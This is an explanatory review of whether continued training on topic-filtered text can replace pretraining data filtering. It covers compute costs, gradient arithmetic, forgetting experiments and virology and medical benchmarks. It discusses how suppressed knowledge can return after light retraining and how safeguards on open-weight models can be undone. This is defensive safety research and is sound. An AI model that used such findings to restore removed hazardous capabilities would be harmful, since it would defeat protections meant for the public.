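# Can continued training on filtered text stand in for filtering the pretraining data?

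## What data filtering does and what continued training would replace

Developers train language models on enormous collections of documents, and the models learn whatever those documents contain, including subjects the developers would rather they had not learned. One response is to filter the pretraining data by deleting documents on a chosen topic before training begins. Filtering can't change a model that has already been trained, so a developer who wants a filtered model has to train a new one from scratch, at great expense. Continued training is a cheaper procedure that takes a finished model, which has already learned the topic, and trains it a little longer on text without the topic. Whether this can substitute for filtering depends on how further training affects knowledge the model already has.

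### How a base model learns

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that really follows in the document and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was only 0.01. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. It shifts them a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. The learning rate sets the size of that step.

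A language model learns facts in the course of learning to predict text. It can predict the last word of "insulin comes from the pancreas" with a low loss only if its weights hold something about insulin. Loss on medical articles that the model has never seen can therefore serve as a rough measure of medical knowledge, though it also falls when a model merely picks up the vocabulary and style of medical writing. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses this measure. It also measures the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, because small models can score near chance on the questions themselves.

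This next-token training produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers usually build it in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens in a stage called "midtraining" and on another 50 or 100 billion to handle long documents. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the first stage used 90 to 95% of the training compute for the preceding generation. In midtraining, also called annealing, the model trains on selected, higher-quality data while the learning rate, which fell during the first stage, rises again and then falls towards zero. Continued pretraining is further next-token prediction on raw text, starting from an existing base model.

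### Filtering, by example

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows ordinary biology but not the specialised virology that could help somebody build a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied a harmless stand-in for this problem. They extracted 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly", and checked every document in their training data for them. They removed any document that contained two or more of the terms, but kept those with fewer, such as a news story that mentions one in passing. In a more lenient version, they removed a flagged document only if a classifier, a small model trained to sort documents, did not label it harmless.

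The strict version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from the annealing stage. O'Brien and colleagues then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on the retained text. They repeated a little of that text so that the model trained on as many tokens as an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. Any large difference between the two models should therefore come from the missing documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used the same paired design at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They kept the two datasets equal in size by drawing the filtered one from a larger pool.

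Filters make mistakes, especially crude ones. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that doing this for medical text reduces medical ability just as much and harms other abilities less.

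Topic filtering differs from quality filtering, which removes spam, repetition and badly formed pages to try to improve the model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies quality filtering and finds that large models trained for long enough do better with the unfiltered pool. That finding does not directly address whether topic filtering can keep a model from learning virology.

### What a new run costs

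O'Brien and colleagues give an unusually full account of their costs. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps on numbers. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. They measured 8.32, mostly because their software recomputed some intermediate results to save memory. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, one run comes to

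8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP

or about 15,632 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. On 128 of these chips the run took about five days. The contract for all the pretraining runs in the project was worth $476,000. Filtering itself added at most 0.83% to the compute of a run. Almost the whole expense lies in having to start over.

Other groups report using compute of the same order. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report about 20,000 H100 hours per run for a model of the same size. They did not have enough compute to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they could not measure how much results would vary by chance. *DataDecide* (2025), which compares many training datasets at small scale, took about 820,000 H100 hours in total. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the nonprofit group behind much of *Deep Ignorance*, told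 Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is so expensive and slow.

Continued training looks very different on the same scale. The figures in the table are those for O'Brien and colleagues' full run, reduced in proportion to the number of tokens.

| Training | Tokens | Share of a full run | FLOP | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 550 billion | 100% | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,632 |
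| Continuation | 5 billion | 0.91% | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 142 |
| Continuation | 1 billion | 0.18% | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 28 |

On the cluster of 128 chips, training on one billion tokens would take roughly a quarter of an hour. At the rate that Tice and colleagues report, it would take about 36 chip-hours rather than 28, which makes no practical difference. At this scale, however, the compute needed for the filter is no longer negligible. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the classifier's training data, label documents and train the classifier, three times as much as continued training on one billion tokens would use. A researcher who reuses an existing filter avoids most of that.

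These savings assume that a short continuation is enough. If continued training needed 55 billion tokens to have the desired effect, it would cost a tenth as much as a new run. That would still be cheap for a company, but a significant expense for a university group.

### Three things that could happen to the knowledge

Filtered continuation, then, means continued pretraining of a model that has already seen the target topic, on retained text only. Take a base model that learned virology in the ordinary way and continue its training on billions of tokens with no virology in them. Then ask it which animals carry hantaviruses. (Rodents do.)

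The model may still answer correctly after the continued training. In that case the training has left the knowledge intact, and someone who wants to use the model for virology doesn't need to train it further.

The model may instead give a vague or wrong answer because continued training has suppressed the knowledge. Suppressed knowledge no longer appears in the model's output, but it is still stored and can be recovered with little training. To a user who only types questions, the model seems not to know the answers, but if an engineer trains it on a handful of virology papers, the old answers return. Some of them are not in those papers, which shows that the model had kept the knowledge.

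With erasure, the user sees the same vague answer, but the engineer has to teach the subject again from the beginning, using about as much text and computing time as for a model that was never trained on it. Knowledge counts as erased when the model relearns it no faster than a comparable model that never had it. The natural reference is a filtered-from-scratch model, trained from random weights on the same retained text.

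A model's learning speed has to be compared with that of a reference model that has no knowledge to recover, because such a model can also learn quickly. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model with about one billion parameters from scratch after removing the most medical fifth of its training text. It then needed only about 100,000 tokens of biomedical articles to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. Someone who saw only that fast improvement might have thought the model was recovering knowledge it already had.

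*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks whose outputs indicate which features an input contains, and examines whether silencing one output removes the corresponding feature from the network. To count as recovered, the silenced output has to rise for inputs that contain the feature and stay low for those that do not. Similarly, a language model that has started to answer "rodents" to every question about disease carriers has not recovered any knowledge of virology.

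Some papers define erasure and suppression differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls a capability erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light further training may restore some of it. Much of that would be suppression under the stricter definition above. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, places an intermediate level, weakened internal representations, between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting. These outcomes have no sharp boundaries between them. Continued training could well erase some facts, suppress others and leave the best-known ones untouched.

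### Taking documents out and putting them in

Filtering is a subtractive intervention, which changes a model by removing documents from its training data. Additive interventions add documents instead. Tice and colleagues did both with text about how AI systems behave. To build their subtractive model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which made up 9.30% of the main training data. Their additive models used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly.

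Late in training, adding documents and leaving them out are no longer symmetrical. A document added in the last billion tokens affects the weights as directly as any other, because the model trains on it. But leaving a document out at that point doesn't undo the effect of similar documents, and there may be hundreds of those in the previous 550 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues tested adding documents late, using 500 million tokens of synthetic documents and 500 million of ordinary text from the previous stage, and found that this shifted their models' choices considerably. They did not run a continuation that only left text out.

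Another difference is that they measured a disposition, a model's tendency to choose one behaviour over another when it can produce both, rather than knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference matters for filtering too, because precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without any particular document behind it. A result about dispositions is therefore weak evidence about facts, and vice versa.

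### What would count as success

Two groups have reason to want filtered continuation to work, and they need different things from it.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, distinguish controlled pretraining experiments, which train models from scratch to isolate the effect of a change, from continual pretraining experiments, which apply the change to a partly trained model. Researchers want to use the second kind because it takes less compute. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a careful version in which researchers return to a saved checkpoint, alter the batches of data that came next, and rerun training from there. This can show the effect of the altered batches, but it cannot undo what the model learned before the checkpoint. Continued training on filtered text has the same problem in an extreme form, because its checkpoint is the finished model.

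For a researcher, continued training succeeds if it predicts what pretraining from scratch on the filtered data would have shown. It should get the direction and rough size of the effect right and rank two filters in the right order. Failures are easy to miss. If continued training leaves the knowledge the filter targets intact, the researcher may conclude that the filter is useless when it would have had a clear effect on a model trained from scratch. If continued training only suppresses that knowledge, the scores may look right until the next stage of training brings it back.

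Developers already have a model and want to remove something from it. Chen and colleagues chose to filter before training partly because it is hard to remove harmful content afterwards without impairing other abilities. How thorough the removal must be depends on who can access the weights. If a company keeps the weights private and outsiders can only send prompts, suppression that holds up against clever prompting may be enough. If it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and suppression offers little protection. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that methods applied after pretraining face a fundamental limit here.

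Even a model that never learned something in pretraining can be taught it later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a protein model trained without viral proteins that, after further training on the withheld sequences, performed about as well on viral proteins as an unfiltered model. The developer's standard is therefore how much text, computing time and expertise someone would need to restore the knowledge.

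A method can meet a developer's standard without meeting a researcher's. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the pretraining data and also interleaved pretraining with steps that raise the loss on the removed medical documents. To reach an unfiltered model's loss, their largest model needed about 20 times as much medical text as a model that was only filtered. A developer would welcome that, but a researcher who used such a model to estimate how much text a filtered model needs would overestimate it by a factor of about 20.

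## What training on text without a topic does to knowledge of it

Continued training on text without virology can change what a model knows about virology only by changing the weights that knowledge depends on. The arithmetic of a single training step partly determines how much those weights change.

### One step on retained text

Two losses matter here. The target loss is the model's average loss on virology documents, and the retained loss is its average loss on everything the filter left in. Each has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on retained text moves every weight a little way against the retained gradient. With learning rate η,

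new weights = old weights − η × g_retained

For a small step, the change in any other loss is roughly that loss's own gradient multiplied by the movement, weight by weight, and added up. Such a sum is called a dot product, so

change in target loss ≈ −η × (g_target · g_retained)

The step uses no virology documents. Virology appears only in g_target, which describes how the loss on virology would change if the weights moved.

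When the two gradients are aligned, their dot product is positive and the target loss falls, so the model gets better at predicting virology papers without seeing one. Text about bacteria or statistics can have this effect because virology papers share its grammar and some of its content. When the gradients are orthogonal, the dot product is zero and the target loss doesn't change. When they are opposed, the dot product is negative and the target loss rises. This happens where the retained text continues the same words differently. For example, after "the virus spread through", a filtered corpus may still contain "the company's network" but never "the lungs", so training on each such sentence makes "the lungs" less likely. A batch of web text contains all of these cases, and the dot product adds them together.

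In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) derived a similar expression for image classifiers. In their simplified network, only the last layer changes. Each new image in a training step then changes the output for an old image by the learning rate, times the overlap between the two images' features, times the error on the new image. If the features don't overlap, the old output stays the same. Training on new images identical to the old ones causes no forgetting either. When they varied the similarity by blending old images into new ones, they found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. If language models behave the same way, ordinary medicine and cell biology are the retained text most likely to disturb knowledge of virology, while recipes and football reports should disturb it very little.

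### Why a rare topic is hard to push out

The model starts its continued training from weights that pretraining has already fitted to a mixture that includes the topic. Suppose virology makes up a share p of that mixture. Pretraining then minimises

total loss = p × target loss + (1 − p) × retained loss

At the minimum the total gradient is zero, so p × g_target + (1 − p) × g_retained = 0, and therefore

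g_retained = −(p / (1 − p)) × g_target

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so training on retained text alone raises the target loss, but only weakly. With p = 0.01, the retained gradient is only 1/99 as long as the target gradient. One step on virology text would lower the target loss by about η × |g_target|², and it would take about 99 steps on retained text to raise it by the same amount.

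Continued training could have a larger effect with a broader filter, because the filter removes more text. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removes 8.42% of documents. If those documents were of average length, the ratio of removed to remaining text would be about 1 to 11.

Large language models don't reach this minimum. Developers usually stop training while more text of almost any kind would still improve the model, so the total gradient is not zero. The part of the gradient that helps with all text can outweigh the small opposing part, and then the target loss falls during filtered continuation, at least at first.

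The derivation is also reliable only for small changes in the weights. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested such a calculation on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They nudged the weights and predicted how much the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one would change for each fact. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.974 to 0.998. But when they used the same calculation to predict which facts a whole training run would make the model forget, all five preregistered predictions failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the calculation. They mostly used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses in some form, the effect of a nudge stopped growing in proportion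 to its size after about ten steps. A continuation of a billion tokens takes hundreds of steps, so the dot product can be used to predict which way the target loss starts to move but not where it ends up.

### A worked example

A model with only two weights is simple enough to follow to the end. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Let

retained loss = x² / 2

target loss = (x − 1)² / 2 + 2(y − 1)²

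The weight x affects how well the model fits both retained text and text on the topic, but the best value is 0 for retained text and 1 for the topic. The weight y affects only the fit to the topic. x is like what the model predicts after common phrases such as "the virus spread through", and y is like what it predicts after "hantaviruses are carried by", a phrase that rarely occurs outside virology. The topic makes up 1% of the training text, and y starts at 0.

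Training on the mixture minimises 0.99 × retained loss + 0.01 × target loss. The slope in x is 0.99x + 0.01(x − 1) = x − 0.01, so x settles at 0.01, close to the value of 0 that retained text alone would give. The slope in y is 0.04(y − 1), so y reaches 1 even though the topic is rare, because the retained text doesn't pull y towards any other value.

With the topic removed, the loss on the retained text has slope x in the first weight and zero in the second. Continued training therefore moves x from 0.01 to 0 and leaves y at 1. A model trained from scratch on the retained text also ends at x = 0, but its y stays at 0.

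| Training | x | y | Retained loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mixture | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.490 |
| On the mixture, then filtered continuation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Filtered from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.500 |

Training from scratch on filtered text raises the target loss by about 2.01 compared with training on the mixture. Continued training on filtered text raises it by about 0.01, or about 0.5% as much. Training for longer changes nothing, because the gradient of the retained loss is zero once x reaches 0.

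The last two rows have the same retained loss, so nobody could tell the two models apart by testing them on retained text. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) makes the general point that when a model has more weights than it needs to fit its data, many settings of the weights can minimise the loss on the retained examples, and some of those settings still carry information about the removed ones. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) compares continued training with retraining in linear regression, with far more weights than examples. If the original training fitted every example exactly, the loss on the retained examples and its gradient are already zero, so further training on them doesn't change the weights.

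The example is extreme in that retained text gives y a gradient of exactly zero. In a language model, almost every weight helps predict almost every kind of text. Knowledge of a topic lies in combinations of weights, and training on retained text may disturb those combinations slightly even though predicting that text doesn't use them.

### Weight decay and noise

One force acts on y even in the two-weight model. Most developers train with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, whatever the data. With decay coefficient λ, a weight that receives no gradient follows

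weight after t steps = (1 − ηλ)^t × starting weight

With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, each step removes three millionths of the weight, so the weight shrinks by about 3% over 10,000 steps. In the example, y falls from 1 to 0.970 and the target loss rises from 0.500 to 0.502.

If a step covers two million tokens, those 10,000 steps use 20 billion tokens. Training on one billion more tokens would take 500 steps and shrink the weight by 0.15%. Halving it would take about 231,000 steps, or 460 billion tokens, which is most of another pretraining run for a model like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Weight decay eventually removes unused knowledge, but at these settings it takes no less compute than starting again.

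Random noise is the other slow force. Each batch is a small sample of the text, so its gradient differs from the average, and these differences move the weights randomly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an experiment close to filtered continuation. They generated sequences of 16 symbols from an artificial grammar with a tree structure. In the main version, each symbol in the tree had six rules for how it could branch. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the full grammar for a million steps. Then they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training only on sequences from the reduced grammar.

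The deleted rules' share of the network's output soon fell from a half to nearly zero. But when Luo and colleagues gave the network a sequence whose earlier part used deleted rules, it still interpreted them correctly and predicted the final symbol almost as well as possible. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

The time until the network stopped producing deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until it stopped understanding them was proportional to 1/η². Over the range tested, cutting the learning rate to a tenth made suppression about ten times slower and the loss of understanding about a hundred times slower. The difference comes from Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly η per step, even if its gradients are tiny. If successive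 gradients agree, the weight travels about ηt in t steps, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If they point up and down at random, most of the steps cancel and the weight travels only about η√t, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/η².

To check that noise was responsible, they changed the loss function so that training stopped lowering the probability of symbols that were already very unlikely. This removed the steady pressure against the deleted rules, but the network's internal representation of them decayed as fast as before. When weight decay was strong enough to act before the noise did, the network lost the rules sooner, after about 1/(ηλ) steps. That would be 333,000 steps for the settings above.

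Their filter removed far more than any filter for web text does. A sequence contains 15 branchings, and each had an even chance of using a deleted rule, so only one in 32,768 sequences from the original grammar would have passed. At every branching, the retained sequences conflicted with half of the network's predictions. A corpus that has lost 1% of its documents conflicts with the old model's predictions much less often, so filtered web text shouldn't be expected to produce the fast suppression seen in this experiment.

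Luo and colleagues also trained a small model on English and French passages and then on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. Soon after step 100, its internal representations of coherent and scrambled French sentences became more alike, a sign that it was losing the ability to understand French. Slow forgetting can therefore begin early, at least in a small model that loses half its training text at once.

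### Facts that disappear and come back

In the grammar experiment, what the network stopped producing did not return. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where lost output does return. They trained a small transformer on short biographies of invented people, which gave each person's birthplace, employer and other attributes. They split the possible values of each attribute into two halves, using one half for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. Once the model had learned all the biographies, they continued training it on 500 new people whose values came from group B's half, without showing it any of the old biographies.

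Recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps. It partly recovered while the model learned the new biographies, although nobody from group A had reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves instead, recall only declined slowly and steadily from the start.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues reduced the problem to an associative memory, a network that stores pairs. Each pair has a key, which stands for the subject of a fact, and a value, which stands for the answer. Every key has a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

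key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × own part

The shared part represents what questions about different facts have in common, such as the phrase "the hometown of". The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. A normalization layer rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and the last layer converts it into a score for each possible answer.

At the start, the model spreads its guesses about an unfamiliar person over both halves of the answers. All the new answers lie in B's half, so every new fact produces partly the same error, namely too much probability on A's half. Gradient descent corrects that error through the keys. Because all keys share a component, the correction moves the hidden states of old facts too:

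rate of change of an old hidden state ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

Every old fact moves in the same direction, towards the new answers, so A's answers now score below those of the other half and recall collapses. But because the facts all move together, the differences between them stay almost intact. When recall was lowest, this simplified model recalled 17% of A's facts, yet for 93% of A's facts it still scored the correct answer highest among the answers in A's half. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight change that acts on the shared component, recall returned to 100%.

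Recovery depends on normalization. Since each hidden state has a fixed length, a growing shared shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Early on this lowers the loss, because for the new facts the distinguishing part still points to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, that part points to the right answers and a large shift drowns it out. In the equation that Palit and colleagues derive, the shift, of size s, grows while

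σ × shared margin > s × individual margin

and shrinks when the inequality reverses. Here σ is the size of the distinguishing part, and each margin measures how strongly one part of the hidden state favours the correct new answer over the model's current guesses. The shared margin soon falls to nearly zero, because a shift can select the right half of the answers but not the right answer within it. The individual margin begins negative and turns positive as the model learns the new facts, and at that point the shift starts to retreat. The shift is common to all facts, so the old ones reappear as it retreats. In a version without normalization, the collapse was permanent.

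The final decline has a different cause. Besides the shared component, each new key has a small random overlap with each old key. Every new fact therefore slightly alters every old one, and the dynamics don't reverse these changes. After about 1,000 steps, the simplified model recalled 55% of A's facts. Removing the shared part of the weight change raised this to 91%, so at that stage the shift still hid far more facts than the drift had destroyed. When the model got an old fact wrong, its answer was twice as likely to belong to the new fact with the most similar key as to a randomly chosen new fact.

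The same separation worked in the transformer. At each point in training, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across A's facts, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. This first transformer had only attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. In a second transformer that also had the usual feed-forward layers, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%.

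They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model that had learned its facts from real text. They tracked 422 simple facts, such as headquarters and citizenship, and the model answered 87% of them correctly. They trained it further on documents about invented people or, in separate runs, about real products whose makers it didn't know, making sure that no new answer began with the same token as an old one. To test for a shared shift, they subtracted the single largest pattern in the change to each weight matrix.

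| New facts | Step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

Subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The old facts partly returned during training when they were about invented people, but never when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to hints in real names. The kind of product suggests the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping the model and training does not undo it. They note that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

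*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on facts one after another. Facts that the model had learned from repeated statements, but could no longer give in answer to any question, still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in the original training. Most of the wrong answers named the newest fact, which is what a shift towards recent answers would produce.

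### How filtered web text compares

Filtered web text meets two of the conditions for a collapse. Current language models have normalization layers, and the facts they learn evidently share enough structure, since OLMo 2 showed the effect.

Continued training on filtered text largely fails to meet the condition that the new answers be concentrated in one region. Removing 1% of a corpus's documents leaves nearly every word in nearly the same proportions as before. Training on what remains therefore resembles the run in which the new answers came from both halves, where recall in the transformer with feed-forward layers fell only to 94% after 1,000 steps. A few words, such as "phlebovirus", disappear from the corpus almost entirely. But a well-trained model already gives "phlebovirus" almost no probability outside virology, so the retained text produces hardly any error that would lower that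 probability further.

Training on related topics may also protect knowledge of the missing one. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 old facts back into training in the simplified model, recall of the others fell only to 50% at its lowest, instead of 17%. Bacteriology and general medicine could protect knowledge of virology in the same way, since they stay in the corpus and their questions have similar kinds of answers.

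Continued training on a narrow selection, such as computer code alone, is more likely to cause a collapse. The model might then fail questions about viruses and much else, even though it still holds most of the answers. Even a broad corpus could produce a small shift away from virology. Names and contexts in ordinary prose give plenty of hints about what follows, as the product names did, so later training might never reverse that shift, and knowledge of virology would stay mildly suppressed.

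Slow drift needs none of these special conditions. It continues as long as the model makes errors on the training text, and it always makes some on natural text, because no model can predict every next word. We can't tell from the experiments how much knowledge drift destroys over a long continuation. The first 400 steps on OLMo 2 covered about 13 million tokens, and a continuation of one billion tokens is 76 times as long. Palit and colleagues also trained on a small set of facts repeated in many phrasings, while web text is mostly new and varied.

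### Forgetting as a change in outputs

In May 2026, a few months before the work on collapse and recovery, Marek, Cho and colleagues defined forgetting as a change in what a model predicts on earlier data (*Forgetting in Language Models*). To prevent it, they added a penalty to the training loss whenever the model's predictions on earlier text moved away from those of the original model. When they trained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web pages and then on mathematics, the penalty removed most of the forgetting.

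Their account explains why continued training on filtered text does little harm to a model's general abilities. The retained text is earlier data of nearly every kind, so training on it keeps the model's predictions for most subjects in place. Nothing keeps the predictions for virology in place, but training on the retained text does little to change them.

The two papers would describe the same model differently. After 80 steps on invented people, OLMo 2 recalled 28% of the old facts, so by a definition based on outputs it had forgotten most of what it knew. The subtraction brought recall back to 77%, which it could not have done if the information were gone. A change in outputs alone therefore does not show that knowledge has left the weights.

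Marek and colleagues also find that a model has to overwrite old knowledge when it runs out of capacity. They cite estimates that language models can store two to four bits per parameter. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. When they trained it further on Spanish, every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and training length because they had no direct measure of it.

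By that measure, the models in *Deep Ignorance* had spare capacity, with about 80 training tokens per parameter. Companies have released some small models trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. In such a model, training on new retained text might well displace knowledge of virology, since overwriting knowledge of an absent topic doesn't raise the loss on retained text. In the two-weight example, y would become useful for predicting retained text.

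## Models that never saw the topic: what ignorance looks like when measured

To measure how much virology a model has lost through continued training on filtered text, a researcher needs to compare it with a model that was never trained on virology. Several groups have trained models from scratch on text with a topic filtered out, then tested them on that topic. These models still answer some questions about the topic correctly, use its vocabulary and understand passages about it. How far they fall behind a model trained on unfiltered text depends heavily on the test.

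### Testing a model for virology

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target topic. They then compared those papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the target papers, which excluded words common throughout biology. They trained their classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled ones were nearly all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite many of these as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the topic in other kinds of text. For the most strictly filtered model, whose scores appear below, they filtered the data with the keyword list alone. Models whose data was also filtered with the classifier, in one or both training stages, scored within 2.4 points of it.

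The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to cover harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. In the multiple-choice version, the model gets the question and all four answers and picks one. In the cloze version, it gets only the question, and its answer is whichever of the four choices it assigns the highest probability after correcting for length. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

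Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868 for the multiple-choice test. For the cloze test, they started again from the full set and dropped the 197 questions that make no sense without the list of answers.

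| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered from scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (868 questions) | 42.97% | 35.37% | 7.60 |
| Cloze (1,076 questions) | 36.34% | 24.44% | 11.90 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 0.52 |

The filtered model scored about 8 points lower than the unfiltered one on one test of the topic and 12 points lower on the other, with almost no loss of general ability. The unfiltered model had relatively little knowledge of the topic for filtering to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they passed 50% on the full benchmark, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size from Meta, scores 72%.

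The filter might also have removed so much exam-like text that the model became worse at multiple-choice questions in general. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the virology questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

The researchers also tested how well the ignorance lasts by training the models further on about 24,000 papers on the target topic, including the papers behind the benchmark's questions. This training ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted relearning throughout, more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. They don't claim the filtered models learned nothing, and they note that 305 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. It is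 about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining. They expect good text on the topic to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the benchmark and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use facts they had not learned in training when those facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract.

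Circuit Breaking, one of the safeguards compared with filtering, produced the opposite pattern. It trains a finished model so that text on the topic no longer produces the usual internal activity. Models with this safeguard scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple choice, so they seemed more ignorant by that test. But they also failed questions whose answers were in the prompt, which the filtered models could answer. A low score can therefore come from damage to the model's handling of a topic as well as from missing knowledge, and supplying the facts in the prompt helps to distinguish the two.

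### Medicine, one token at a time

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford mostly measured knowledge by the loss on medical articles. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. A classifier marked medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, which they call removal, a placeholder replaced each one, so the model never saw it.

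The compute slowdown from filtering is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. It grew with model size, and for the largest model it was about 30 with whole-document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its parameter count, so compute rises with the square of that count. A slowdown of 30 means that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical articles about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 21 million parameters. But the smallest model they trained had 61 million and used about 1/870 of the compute of the largest, so the figure of 7,000 appears to extend the trend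 well beyond the models they trained. The effect is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers picked up medical words from the question but almost always misused them, as in an answer that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

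Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. At least in the larger models, the classifiers could still separate medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. They were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Unfamiliar words may be enough to mark a text as medical, whereas distinguishing two branches of medicine requires some knowledge of them. So if medical text can still be identified from a model's internal activity after continued training on filtered text, that is only weak evidence that the model has kept its medical knowledge.

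### Why an ignorant model can beat chance

In the virology tests, the filtered model answered 35% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, 10 points above random guessing. Those 10 points do not show that the filter failed to remove some virology.

Part of the score probably comes from clues in the answers. The filtered model scored 49% on the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as too easy to guess. The remaining questions are harder to guess, but many may still contain clues, because they dropped a question only if all three larger models got it right. Text that merely resembles biology can also help a model guess. When they trained filtered models on documents full of deliberate errors, the scores often rose.

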